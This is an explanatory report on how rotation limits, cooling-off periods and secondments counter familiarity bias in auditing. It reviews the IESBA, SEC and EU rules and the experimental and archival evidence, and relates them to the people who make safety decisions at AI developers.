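# Rotation, cooling-off periods and outside secondments as safeguards against familiarity bias in AI safety decisions

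## What a familiarity threat is and which measures are meant to counter it

A familiarity threat is the risk that a long or close relationship makes a reviewer too sympathetic to the party under review or too trusting of it. The term comes from accountancy. An auditor who has checked the same company's books for ten years knows its managers, has signed off its methods many times, and may have stopped asking questions that a newcomer would ask. Bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and civil servants run the same risk. Their institutions have tried to reduce it by rotating staff after a fixed number of years, by making them wait before they move between overseeing an organisation and working for it, and by bringing in outsiders.

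Developers of the most capable AI models face a version of this problem. Before releasing a model, they have some staff test it for dangerous abilities and others judge whether the results are good enough. These staff may work for years beside the colleagues whose work they judge. Whether rotation, cooling-off periods and secondments would help depends on how well these measures have worked elsewhere and how much expertise a developer would lose by adopting them.

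### The five threats in the accountants' code

The standard definition of a familiarity threat comes from the global code of ethics set by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). Under the code, it is the threat that an accountant with a long or close relationship to a client or employer will be "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". IESBA's *Now Available* (2025) announced the release of the code's 2025 edition in October 2025. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the rulebook of a large professional body based in London, consists of the first volume of that edition.

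Sympathy and acceptance are different failings. A sympathetic reviewer wants the other side to do well, but a reviewer can become too accepting without any such wish. For example, an auditor who has found a company's stock count correct six years running may check it less carefully in the seventh. The definition also mentions employers, so it covers people who judge work done inside their own organisation.

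IESBA lists four other threats besides familiarity. A self-interest threat comes from something the reviewer stands to gain or lose, such as shares in the client, and can arise even when the reviewer knows nobody there. A self-review threat is the risk that reviewers will not properly examine an earlier judgment, made by them or their colleagues, that they must rely on. An advocacy threat arises when a reviewer promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers. An intimidation threat is the risk that real or perceived pressure will deter the reviewer from acting objectively.

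One situation can create several threats at once. IESBA notes that long service on an audit creates a self-interest threat as well as a familiarity threat, since the auditor may fear losing an old client or a friendship with one of its managers. A measure can therefore remove one threat and leave the other in place.

Under IESBA's code, audit firms must consider an auditor's years of service and seniority, how often the auditor meets the client's leaders, how close their personal relationship is, and how far anyone more senior supervises the work. Some factors concern the client. If a manager whom the auditor has known for a decade resigns, the threat falls even though the auditor has not moved. The code also recognises that an auditor can become too familiar with the financial statements themselves, apart from the people who prepare them.

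### Independence in fact and in appearance

A reviewer is independent in fact, which IESBA calls "independence of mind", when their judgment is free of influences that would compromise it. They are independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no reason to doubt that judgment. In IESBA's test, the outsider is a hypothetical reasonable person who weighs all the facts that the accountant knew or could be expected to know. This person need not be an accountant but must understand enough to assess the accountant's conclusions.

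Under an older version of IESBA's rules, an audit could be independent in fact without appearing so. The rules let a partner hold a key role in the audit of a listed company for seven years, step away for two, and return for another seven. In a consultation paper, IESBA pointed out that one person could therefore serve for 14 years out of 16, and acknowledged that "a perception issue exists". If such a partner was as sceptical in the last year as in the first, the audit would be independent in fact, but a shareholder who looked at the dates would still have good reason to doubt it. IESBA had already proposed, in an earlier draft of the changes, to lengthen the break from two years to five for the partner in charge of the audit, citing concern about the appearance of independence. The 2025 code includes the five-year break, which limits that partner to 11 years in any 16.

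The opposite case, in which a reviewer looks independent but is not, is harder to detect. A reviewer with two years' service and a clean record may still be hoping for a job offer from the client. Limits on service protect the appearance of independence almost automatically, because outsiders can count years of service. Whether they also improve judgment is an empirical question that is much less settled.

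### Four measures and the causes they act on

At least three things can bias a reviewer who has been close to an organisation for a long time. The first is liking and trusting the people there. The second is commitment to past judgments, which makes it awkward to object this year to something the reviewer approved last year. The third is the hope of a future job with the organisation. IESBA classifies that hope as self-interest, but it often grows out of the same contact, and regulators tend to write rules on it alongside those on familiarity.

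Rotation replaces the reviewer after a set number of years. It directly reduces social closeness, and the successor has no past approvals of their own to defend. Regulators also expect a newcomer to notice what a predecessor had come to accept, which is called the fresh-look effect. How far rotation weakens commitment to past judgments depends on who leaves. In partner rotation, a new person leads the audit but the audit firm stays, so the new partner inherits the firm's earlier opinions and may embarrass colleagues by reversing them. Firm rotation replaces the whole firm, which removes that tie as well. Both kinds lose some client-specific knowledge, which is what a reviewer learns about one organisation and cannot use at another. Neither does much to reduce a reviewer's hope of a job with the organisation under review.

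A tenure limit caps how long a person may hold a post, whether or not they have a similar post to move to. For example, under the European Union's 2014 audit regulation, the chair of the committee that coordinates Europe's audit overseers serves four years and must then wait four years before serving again. Such a limit addresses closeness and past judgments in the same way as rotation. It could make the job motive worse, because someone whose post ends next year has a reason to stay on good terms with possible employers.

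A cooling-off period makes a reviewer wait before working for a party they reviewed, or before reviewing a former employer. Delaying a move to the reviewed party is meant to reduce the influence that the hope of a job there has on the reviewer. US law and the IESBA code both make senior auditors wait roughly a year before joining a client. The wait before reviewing a former employer is meant to weaken the influence of old friendships and the temptation to defend one's own earlier work. The EU regulation bars people from inspecting an audit firm until three years after they leave it, and requires those who run national oversight authorities to have spent three years entirely outside the audit profession. Cooling-off periods are the main limit on the revolving door, the movement of staff between a reviewing body and the organisations it reviews. They have no effect on an auditor who stays with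 one client for twenty years and doesn't consider leaving.

Secondment, in which a person works temporarily inside one organisation while another still employs them, is harder to classify. A secondee whose salary and promotion come from elsewhere should have less to gain from the host, and has none of the host's earlier decisions to defend. But working beside the host's staff every day produces social closeness. IESBA treats the loan of an audit firm's staff to a client as a possible source of familiarity. Under the code in ACCA's rulebook, the loan must be short, the borrowed staff may not take on management responsibilities, and the firm may have to keep them off the audit team. IESBA warns that safeguards are "often not available" if the loan aligns the firm too closely with management's views. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because an accountant on loan helps the client run its business,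 whereas a developer might invite a safety secondee to criticise its work.

IESBA also lists measures that keep the auditor's knowledge in use without removing the auditor. A firm can change the auditor's tasks, have someone from outside the team check the work, or arrange regular quality reviews of the audit.

### Two different waits with one name

Much of the literature uses "cooling-off" both for the break that a rotated auditor takes before returning to a client and for the wait before an auditor takes a job there. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, used separate terms in 2003. Its release on new audit rules, *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, calls the break a "time out" and the wait a "cooling off" period. IESBA uses "cooling-off" for the break. *Exposure Draft 02/21* (2021), from Australia's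 ethics board for accountants (APESB), applies the word to a two-year gap, meant to guard against self-review, before the partner who led an audit may become the internal quality reviewer of the same client's audit.

The SEC's usage is clearer. A time-out period is how many years a rotated reviewer must stay away before returning to the same client, while a cooling-off period applies when someone moves between the reviewer's side and the client's. Because the reviewer can return after a time-out, it has to be long enough for ties to loosen and for a successor to form an independent view. During the time-out, IESBA also bars an audit partner from advising the audit team or the client on technical questions that affect the audit, managing the firm's relationship with the client, or taking any other work that brings frequent contact with the client's senior managers.

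### The audit rotation rules

The US Congress made partner rotation a legal requirement in section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A firm may not audit a listed company if the lead partner, or the partner who reviews the audit, has worked on that company's audit in each of the five previous fiscal years (U.S. Code). Congress did not say how long the partner must then stay away. The SEC set this period at five years and required other partners to rotate under less strict terms (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Before the SEC's rule, the American profession's own standard allowed the lead partner to serve for seven years, followed by two years off.

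The European Union went further and limited how long an audit firm can keep an engagement. The purpose was to "address the familiarity threat", according to a recital quoted in guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit overseers. The article that sets the limits has applied in its present form since June 2016, according to Better Regulation's legal database entry *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*.

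| Legal text | Who must leave | Longest service | Time-out period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: U.S. Code and Code of Federal Regulations | Lead partner and reviewing partner | 5 consecutive years | 5 years |
| US: Code of Federal Regulations | Other audit partners | 7 consecutive years | 2 years |
| European Union regulation, Article 17 | Audit firm | 10 years; member states may allow 20 with a public tender or 24 with a joint audit; regulators may exceptionally add up to 2 | 4 years |
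| European Union regulation, Article 17 | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| IESBA code, in ACCA | Partner in charge of the audit | 7 cumulative years | 5 years |
| IESBA code, in ACCA | Partner responsible for the quality review | 7 cumulative years | 3 years |
| IESBA code, in ACCA | Other key audit partners | 7 cumulative years | 2 years |

The European and IESBA rules cover "public interest entities", chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers. IESBA counts years cumulatively, so a short absence does not reset the count. A partner who leads an audit for four years and takes three off may lead it for only three more before taking the full break. EU member states may limit firms to fewer than ten years. To ease changes of personnel, the EU also requires firms to rotate their senior audit staff gradually, person by person, and requires an outgoing firm to give its successor access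 to its earlier reports to the audit committee and regulators.

The SEC described deciding which partners to rotate as balancing the need for a "fresh look" against continuity and competence. Its first proposal covered nearly every partner on an audit, and one commenter calculated that a single multinational client would then lose 181 partners in 88 countries. The final rule is based on how much responsibility a partner has for the decisions that shape the accounts and how close the partner is to the client's senior management. Lead partners have substantial responsibility and work closely with senior management. The SEC left out tax and valuation specialists, and the technical experts at a firm's head office whom audit teams consult, because they usually have little responsibility for those decisions, little contact with senior management, or both.

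Regulators also allow outside checks in place of rotation where qualified people are scarce. The SEC exempts firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed clients if the US audit regulator reviews each affected audit at least every three years. IESBA accepts a similar exemption where a national regulator grants one and sets other conditions, such as regular outside review. The American rules may change. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reported in June that the SEC was re-examining its independence requirements as a whole, although its chief accountant denied any plan to weaken them.

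### Who makes safety judgments at an AI developer

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will require before training, using or releasing a model that has them. The developer usually both writes the framework and judges whether it has met the conditions.

A safety decision role is a post at such a company whose holder judges, or advises on, whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. Three groups of employees hold such roles, and a fourth group works alongside them from outside:

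- Internal evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, for tendencies such as deception, and for weaknesses in the safeguards.
- Members of safety advisory groups read the evaluators' results and recommend a decision to the company's leaders. OpenAI has a group of this name, with one-year terms.
- The officer responsible for the safety framework looks after the document and checks that the company follows it. At Anthropic the title is Responsible Scaling Officer.
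- Embedded evaluators belong to another organisation but have employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, often on site.

IESBA's definition of familiarity fits all four groups, since it covers employers as well as clients. The rest of the audit model fits less well. The first three groups draw their salaries from the company they judge, and many of their members own shares in it. An auditor with a direct shareholding in a client could not work on the audit. Rotation does not remove that financial interest, and an evaluator who rotates within a company still has the same employer.

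IESBA bars anyone from the audit team who held a post with influence over the client's accounts during the period under audit. An engineer who helps train a model and then joins the team testing it is in much the same position. An embedded evaluator resembles an accountant on loan, except that the host may also offer the evaluator a permanent job. The SEC's two considerations, responsibility for the decision and contact with the company's leaders, also apply to AI safety. The framework officer and the head of an advisory group have a great deal of both, so they would be the natural first candidates for a limit on service. A biologist who runs one specialised test is more like the tax specialist whom the SEC exempted.

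## What theory and experiments say about rotation

A reviewer who stays in one post learns more about the organisation each year, but may also become less willing to challenge it. Most arguments about rotation depend on which effect is larger. Researchers still frame the question using the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality, which is the joint probability that the auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach" (quoted in Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, *Measuring Audit Quality*).

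### Detection multiplied by reporting

DeAngelo's definition combines two probabilities. Detection is the chance that the auditor finds a problem that exists. Reporting is the chance that the auditor discloses a problem after finding it. Audit quality is their product:

audit quality = detection × reporting

For example, an auditor who finds 80% of the problems and reports 90% of those brings 72% of them to light.

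Auditors detect more errors when they run more tests and when they know where a company's accounts have gone wrong before. Whether they report those errors depends on their independence. *Essays on Experimental Audit Research* (van Elten, 2018) reviews the experiments on firm rotation and finds that supporters mostly expect rotation to strengthen reporting, while opponents mostly expect it to weaken detection. Both could be right, and van Elten suggests that this is why studies of company records disagree about whether rotation helps.

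Familiarity can lower either factor. A sympathetic auditor may find a problem and let it pass, which lowers reporting. An auditor who has become too accepting may stop looking, which lowers detection even as their knowledge of the company grows. For simplicity, the example below counts all the harm from familiarity as reduced reporting.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor can serve one client for up to seven years. The chance that the auditor detects a problem rises quickly at first, then levels off as the auditor runs out of new things to learn. The chance that the auditor reports a detected problem starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.04 a year. These numbers are invented.

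| Year of service | Detection | Reporting | Quality that year | Average quality if the auditor leaves after this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.592 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.653 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.664 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.648 | 0.606 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.623 | 0.609 |
| 7 | 0.835 | 0.71 | 0.593 | 0.607 |

Over several decades, average quality is highest, at about 0.61, when the company changes auditors every six years. Quality peaks in year four, but changing auditors then gives a lower average because every change sends the company back to year one, when quality is only 0.475. Keeping an auditor for another year raises the average if that year's quality is above the average so far. Quality in year six is 0.623, above the 0.606 average of the first five years. In year seven it would drop to 0.593, below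 the six-year average.

The exact limit matters little near the best point. Limits of five, six and seven years give averages within 0.003 of each other. A two-year limit lowers quality by about an eighth compared with a six-year limit.

The best length of service changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Quality peaks in | Best length of service | Average quality at that length |
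|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | Year 4 | 6 years | 0.609 |
| Familiarity sets in slowly: reporting falls by 0.02 a year | Year 5 | At least 7 years | 0.655 at 7 years |
| Familiarity sets in fast: reporting falls by 0.08 a year | Year 3 | 4 years | 0.550 |
| Knowledge goes stale: detection is 0.50, then 0.60, then stays at 0.62 | Year 2 | 3 years | 0.520 |
| Familiarity sets in fast and knowledge goes stale | Year 2 | 2 years | 0.499 |
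| A good handover: each new auditor starts with detection at 0.65, the year-two level | Year 3 | 4 years | 0.669 |

If an organisation changes so fast that what a reviewer learned two years ago no longer helps, a long-serving reviewer has little advantage over a newcomer, so frequent rotation loses less expertise. Average quality is still lower than in the original example, because nobody gets to know the organisation well.

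A good handover also favours shorter service, but it raises quality too. It is doubtful how much knowledge a handover can pass on. In an experiment by Joe and Vandervelde, which van Elten describes, professional auditors looked for fraud and weak controls at a fictional company. Some had first done a separate task that taught them about the company's business, while others had only read a colleague's papers from that task. More knowledge carried over when the same person did both tasks.

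The rate at which reporting falls as a relationship lengthens is the hardest number to measure in real life. When an auditor finds a problem and doesn't report it, outsiders usually learn of neither the problem nor the decision to keep quiet. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in company records. As Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey point out in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, auditors tend to drop their most aggressive clients, and companies with aggressive accounts tend to go through many auditors. Long relationships would therefore be associated with cleaner accounts even if auditors never improved. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to long or short relationships, but they have to compress years into an hour or two.

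### The income an incumbent hopes to keep

Economists attribute the fall in reporting to financial incentives. An audit firm spends heavily in its first year with a client to learn the business, then earns a profit on the fee each year after that. The client's managers usually have a large say in whether the firm stays, so a firm that objects to the accounts may lose many years of income.

Firm rotation limits that loss. A firm with three years left can lose at most three years' margin, and a firm in its last year has no future income from the client to protect. Compulsory rotation also makes departures less embarrassing. Investors may suspect that something went wrong when a company chooses to drop its auditor, but they learn nothing from a departure that the law requires. Partner rotation has much less effect on income, since the firm keeps the client.

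*An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (Dopuch, King and Schwartz, 2001) tested the income argument with students. In each round, a student playing the manager made an investment, and another playing the auditor privately learned whether it was good and reported on it. Managers gained when the report was favourable. Auditors earned a flat fee but risked a fine if their report contradicted what they knew. In the basic version, which ran for 25 rounds, a manager could dismiss an auditor after an unfavourable report, and the auditor then earned nothing for at least one round.

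The researchers compared four sets of rules. One left managers free to keep or dismiss their auditors, one made them keep an auditor for a time, one forced a change after at most four rounds, and one combined the last two rules. Auditors were less willing to issue biased reports under the two sets that required rotation. Where nothing forced a change, many managers kept the same auditor for several rounds, and these longer relationships produced more favourable reports. They also led managers to invest more, which suggests that a stable relationship had some economic value.

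The experiment supports the claim that people distort their reports less when they have less future income at stake. Van Elten notes that standard economic theory already predicts this. The experiment does not isolate the effect of friendship or trust, because the game paid auditors to please managers. Only the manager received the auditor's report, so a truthful auditor may have been avoiding a fine rather than protecting investors.

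Wang and Tuttle used a different game in 2009, in which students playing auditors and managers negotiated the value of an asset by typing messages. Some pairs could stay together for all 20 rounds, while others had to separate after three. Auditors facing rotation cooperated less with managers. Van Elten doubts that this reflects greater independence, because a tough negotiator may simply dislike losing money. The threat of unemployment was also weak, since almost no auditor who lost a client stayed out of work for more than one round.

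Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez gave professional auditors a list of eight errors in a fictional client's accounts, four of them large enough to matter, and asked which ones they would raise with management. They told some of the auditors that the client had invited other firms to bid for next year's audit. Van Elten reports that those auditors raised fewer errors. This suggests a problem with the European Union's option of letting audit firms serve longer after a public tender. A tender gives a company the chance to change firms, but it may make the incumbent more eager to please just before the decision.

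Limiting what a firm can earn from a client can also harm detection. A firm that must leave in a few years has less time to recover the cost of learning the client's business, so it may spend less on learning it or send its best people to clients it can keep. Supporters of rotation reply that firms could charge higher fees to cover the cost, and that shareholders would pay those fees for an auditor they trusted more. Van Elten's survey found few experiments on how rotation affects detection.

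### Knowing that a successor will check the work

An auditor about to leave knows that a successor will soon read the files. If the successor finds an error that the auditor missed or excused, the auditor's reputation suffers. Expecting a successor could therefore improve the auditor's work before the handover. The effect should be stronger when the successor comes from a rival firm and has less reason than a colleague to protect the auditor.

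In 2006, Arel, Brody and Pany gave professional accountants a written case in which a client refused to make a large correction to its accounts. In one version, the accountant's firm had to hand over the audit after the current year to a successor, who would review the work and might find unreported errors. Accountants who read this version were more likely to say they would qualify their opinion, which means stating publicly that they disagreed with part of the accounts.

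van Elten criticises the design on two grounds. The text told participants that the successor would easily see how they had handled the dispute, which may have steered them towards the answer the researchers expected. And nobody faced a real successor or a real angry client. The two versions also differed in more than the successor's check, because an accountant whose firm must leave has no future fees from that client to protect.

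Rotation can also reduce a reviewer's effort in the last year before they leave. In *Audit effort affected by partner rotation and board inspections, study finds* (University of Kansas, 2021), the researcher Winn describes an experiment in which audit partners put less effort into a client they were about to leave. She compares them to workers who have decided to change jobs. Partners put in more effort when they expected an inspection by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, which offset the effect of the coming rotation. A successor alone may therefore be too weak a check on a reviewer who is losing interest. Records of partner changes and repeat inspections provide a test of this idea outside the laboratory.

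### Bias that the reviewer does not notice

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most biased auditors never consciously decide whether to speak up, a decision in which their income and reputation would matter. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly, even when they try to be fair. Research cited in the paper shows that professionals are as prone to this as anyone else. An auditor can therefore approve misleading accounts and sincerely believe they are accurate.

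The article calls the gradual build-up of these pressures "moral seduction" and illustrates it with four successive audits. In the first year, the auditor lets through a barely acceptable accounting practice. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the third year, the accounts clearly break the rules, but the auditor approves them and hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. In the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering up the problem together. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how the audit firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

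They also cite evidence that people more readily approve a biased proposal from someone else than make one themselves. This is a problem for auditing because an auditor's job is to accept or reject figures the client has prepared.

Penalties are a poor remedy for this kind of bias. A fine can deter someone who knows they are doing wrong, but an auditor who sincerely believes the accounts has no reason to expect one. Even an auditor with doubts must weigh a certain loss now, such as an angry client, against a punishment that may come years later or never. Moore and colleagues add that accountability can make bias worse when people must justify themselves to a boss or client whose opinions they know, because they tend to look for reasons to agree. Accountability works better when people answer to respected experts whose views are hard to guess.

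Arthur Andersen had an internal group meant to provide that kind of check, but the firm's leaders overruled its advice on Enron. The authors call for legal protection of such groups and say that requiring companies to change audit firms would reduce the influence of past decisions. They regard the partner rotation required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as more cosmetic than real.

Several experiments with auditors support parts of this account. Hatfield, Jackson and Vandervelde asked experienced auditors how much a client should correct an error that had grown from trivial to serious since the previous year. Auditors who had decided how to treat the error when it was small proposed smaller corrections than auditors who had inherited the issue. Because the researchers varied past involvement directly, the study gives fairly strong evidence that a reviewer's earlier decisions affect later ones,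 but it does not show how the effect changes over ten years.

Tan found a similar effect on memory. Some auditors judged whether a fictional company could stay in business, then judged it again with new facts for the following year. Others made only the second judgment, after reading a predecessor's first one. Van Elten reports that making both judgments led auditors to focus more on facts that fitted the first. The newcomers were less attached to the earlier judgment, as the fresh-look effect predicts.

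Even brief friendly contact can affect a reviewer's judgment. In *Prompting the Benefit of the Doubt* (Kachelmeier and van Landuyt, 2017), some students playing auditors answered a few questions together with the person whose figures they would check. This modest bond led them to demand smaller corrections when the evidence of an error was uncertain, but not when the size of the error was certain. If the same holds for longer relationships, familiarity should do most harm where reviewers rely on judgment. The experiment also suggests that a newly rotated reviewer could lose some of their detachment within weeks.

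### When rotation reduces effort

In *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers* (2015), Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey tested whether newcomers are more sceptical. They recruited 226 American college students, paired them anonymously over a computer network and had them play 20 rounds. The researchers never mentioned auditing.

In each round, the student in the manager's role chose between two options that stood for cautious and aggressive accounting, then told the other player, truthfully or not, which one they had chosen. The student in the auditor's role chose between a cheap, low-effort check and an expensive one. Low effort paid best if the manager had been cautious and worst if the manager had been aggressive. Half of the students kept the same partner throughout, and the rest changed partners every round. Before choosing, some auditors had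 to estimate the chance that the manager was being honest, and others the chance that the manager was being dishonest. The researchers treat the auditors who were asked about dishonesty as being in a sceptical frame of mind.

The Colombian accountants' institute INCP republished a magazine report with the results, *Auditor rotation may actually inhibit skepticism*:

| What the auditor had to judge | Low effort, same partner | Low effort, new partner each round | Aggressive accounts met low effort, same partner | Aggressive accounts met low effort, new partner each round |
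|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 64% | 53% | 33% | 23% |
| Dishonesty | 54% | 64% | 25% | 38% |

In an experiment Bowlin and colleagues published in 2015, rotation helped when auditors were looking for honesty. When they were looking for dishonesty, rotation made them choose low effort more often and let more aggressive accounts through. Rotation and scepticism each worked fairly well alone, with aggressive accounts getting past auditors in 23% and 25% of rounds respectively, but together they produced the worst result, 38%. These figures come from the original article, to which Bowlin and colleagues published a one-page correction in 2024.

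The researchers explain the pattern with support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities. An auditor who has dealt with a manager many times can easily think of reasons to believe whatever they are considering. They find support for honesty and relax if they are asking whether the manager is honest, but find support for dishonesty and check harder if they are asking whether the manager is lying. A newcomer has less material for either conclusion. *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality* concludes that scepticism appears to benefit from a long relationship. The journal article suggests that training auditors to look for dishonesty may be a cheaper way to improve audits than rotating them.

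That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Changing partners every round is like barring auditors from ever seeing a client twice, whereas real rules allow five to ten years or more. The pairs who stayed together never met, so they could learn each other's habits but had little chance to become friends. Auditors also had no reason to fear losing a client, because the game guaranteed them work in the next round. The experiment does show that not knowing a client can make a newcomer less suspicious as well as less trusting. It did not test whether a reviewer becomes too trusting after years of lunches and shared projects.

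van Elten ran an experiment in which players could form something closer to a relationship. It involved 240 students in groups of three. An investor put money into a venture, a manager proposed how much to pay back, and an auditor negotiated with the manager on the investor's behalf before approving or rejecting the final offer. Players who stayed together for several rounds did develop closer relationships, but this made the auditors better at their job. They looked for solutions that served both sides and were more willing to reject a bad final offer, so investors were best protected when auditors stayed.

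The benefit disappeared when auditors had too little power over managers, which matters because many reviewers can only give advice. The result also fits Arruñada and Paz-Ares's 1997 argument that trust lets auditors and clients share information easily and settle disputes. As in the other games, though, the relationship lasted for one session and involved no shared career or years of past approvals.

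### How investors see partner and firm rotation

The experiments above concern independence in fact. *Auditor Rotation and the Appearance of Independence* (Kaplan and Mauldin, 2008) examines how independent auditors appear to outsiders. Non-professional investors judged an auditor's independence when a company rotated only the partner and when it replaced the whole firm. Changing the firm did not make the auditor seem more independent than changing the partner.

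Partner rotation may give ordinary investors most of the reassurance that firm rotation would, at a much lower cost. But investors who read a short description cannot see whether the auditor's judgment has improved. They may also overlook the new partner's tie to the firm's earlier opinions, which an expert might take more seriously.

### Changing who assigns, pays and checks the auditor

The largest experiment in this group took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to change this system in about half of a sample of 473 plants.

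In those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, while the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much pollution varies between plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one,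 so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest auditors.

The Gujarat experiment is stronger than the laboratory studies in one respect, because real auditors had real money at stake and the researchers could compare their reports with independent measurements. However, it did not test rotation. Random assignment broke up some existing relationships, but the researchers changed payment and checking at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from separating auditors from familiar clients. The auditors' problem also looks more like deliberate misreporting for money than unconscious trust. Independent checks work well for chimney smoke, which a second person can measure again, but they are harder to apply when a reviewer mainly makes judgments, such as whether a weak sign of danger deserves more investigation.

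## Company audit records: changing the partner

Company records cover real partners over years of service, unlike laboratory games. Many countries limit how long a partner can audit the same company, which has produced thousands of compulsory changes to study. The two strongest studies disagree. One found that Chinese auditors corrected more errors around a compulsory change of partner, while the other found that the quality of American audits hardly varied over a partner's five years. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what each team counted as quality.

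### How researchers measure audit quality

Since outsiders cannot see which errors an auditor missed or let pass, researchers have to rely on stand-ins.

Audit adjustments are corrections that an auditor gets a company to make to its draft accounts before publication. They are the measure closest to DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, because an adjustment happens only if the auditor both detects an error and insists on correcting it. But the number of adjustments also depends on how many errors the draft contained, so a company with careful bookkeepers needs few, however good its auditor is. Most researchers cannot use this measure because companies keep their drafts private.

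A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. It counts against the audit of the year that contained the error, because the auditor let the error through. But the announcement may come years later, and it can count in favour of the auditor then in place, who may have found the error. Restatements also leave out errors that nobody discovers.

Accruals are the part of a company's profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as sales on credit. They include estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, which managers can bend to flatter their results. Many researchers predict a company's normal accruals from factors such as sales growth and equipment, and treat the remainder as "abnormal". A large remainder may come from manipulation, an honest mistake or an unusual business. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and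 Leuz (2017) use total accruals instead because the two-step calculation has statistical flaws, but they still call the measure indirect.

Inspection findings measure audit quality more directly, because a regulator's inspector reads the audit file and judges whether the evidence in it supported the auditor's opinion. However, inspectors read only a small share of files and deliberately choose riskier audits, so their findings do not describe the average audit.

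### More corrections around a compulsory change in China

*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses confidential figures from China's Ministry of Finance on audit adjustments at all listed companies from 2006 to 2010. Chinese rules required both the partner leading an audit and the partner reviewing it to rotate after five years.

Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first, according to the summary in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025). The last-year rise fits the idea that auditors take more care when a successor will check their work, and the first-year rise fits the fresh-look effect.

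The study's main strength is that the law set the date of each change. When a company and its auditor part early, a quarrel over the accounts may have caused both the departure and the corrections, but a quarrel does not cause a change that the law requires after five years. The adjustments are harder to interpret, because a new partner may ask for changes out of preference for a different accounting treatment, even if the old one was acceptable. The result also implies that partners corrected less in the middle of their terms, so any gain from rotation came in two years out of five.

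### A flat line in the American data

American audit reports did not name the partner in charge until 2017, so Gipper and colleagues used confidential data from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Their sample covers 3,333 clients of the six largest audit firms from 2008 to 2014, or 17,903 company-years. It includes 2,385 changes of partner at the five-year limit. The companies made up 85% of the American stock market by value.

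The researchers estimated how each measure of quality changed with each extra year a partner served. For accruals and restatements, they compared each company with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference between companies. They also controlled for the calendar year and for how long the audit firm had had the client. They had too little data on inspections and internal controls to do this, so for those measures they compared audits by the same audit firm in the same year.

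| Measure | Average | Change per year of partner's service | Implied change from year 1 to year 5 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute size of accruals | 8.0% of total assets | −0.02 points | −0.08 points | No |
| Accounts that later needed restating | 17.2% of company-years | −0.1 points | −0.4 points | No |
| Announcement of a restatement | 5.9% of company-years | −0.5 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
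| Auditor flagged weak controls in accounts later restated | 10.2% of those accounts | −0.3 points | −1.2 points | No |
| Adverse finding by the regulator's inspectors | 34.2% of inspected audits | +0.6 points | +2.4 points | No |
| Adverse finding by the firm's own inspectors | 26.1% of inspected audits | +0.1 points | +0.4 points | No |

Only the rate of restatement announcements changed clearly. It was an estimated two percentage points lower in a partner's fifth year than in the first, a difference equal to about a third of the average rate. New partners therefore seem to uncover some errors that their predecessors had accepted. The accounts that new partners approved were no more accurate, though, since errors discovered later were about as common in the first year as in the fifth.

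Gipper and colleagues argue that their sample was large enough to detect any effect that mattered. This is true of accruals, where they could have detected a yearly change as small as 0.07% of total assets, but less so of the regulator's inspections, which covered only 1,560 of the audits. The margin of error for those inspections is wide enough to include a rise in adverse findings of about nine percentage points over a partner's term. The researchers also tested major findings by firms' own inspectors, which occurred in 8.8% of inspected audits. These rose by 0.8 percentage points a year, just short of the usual standard of significance. The researchers do not treat this as evidence that audit quality declined, which is reasonable for one borderline result among many tests, but the rise is in the direction one would expect from a familiarity threat.

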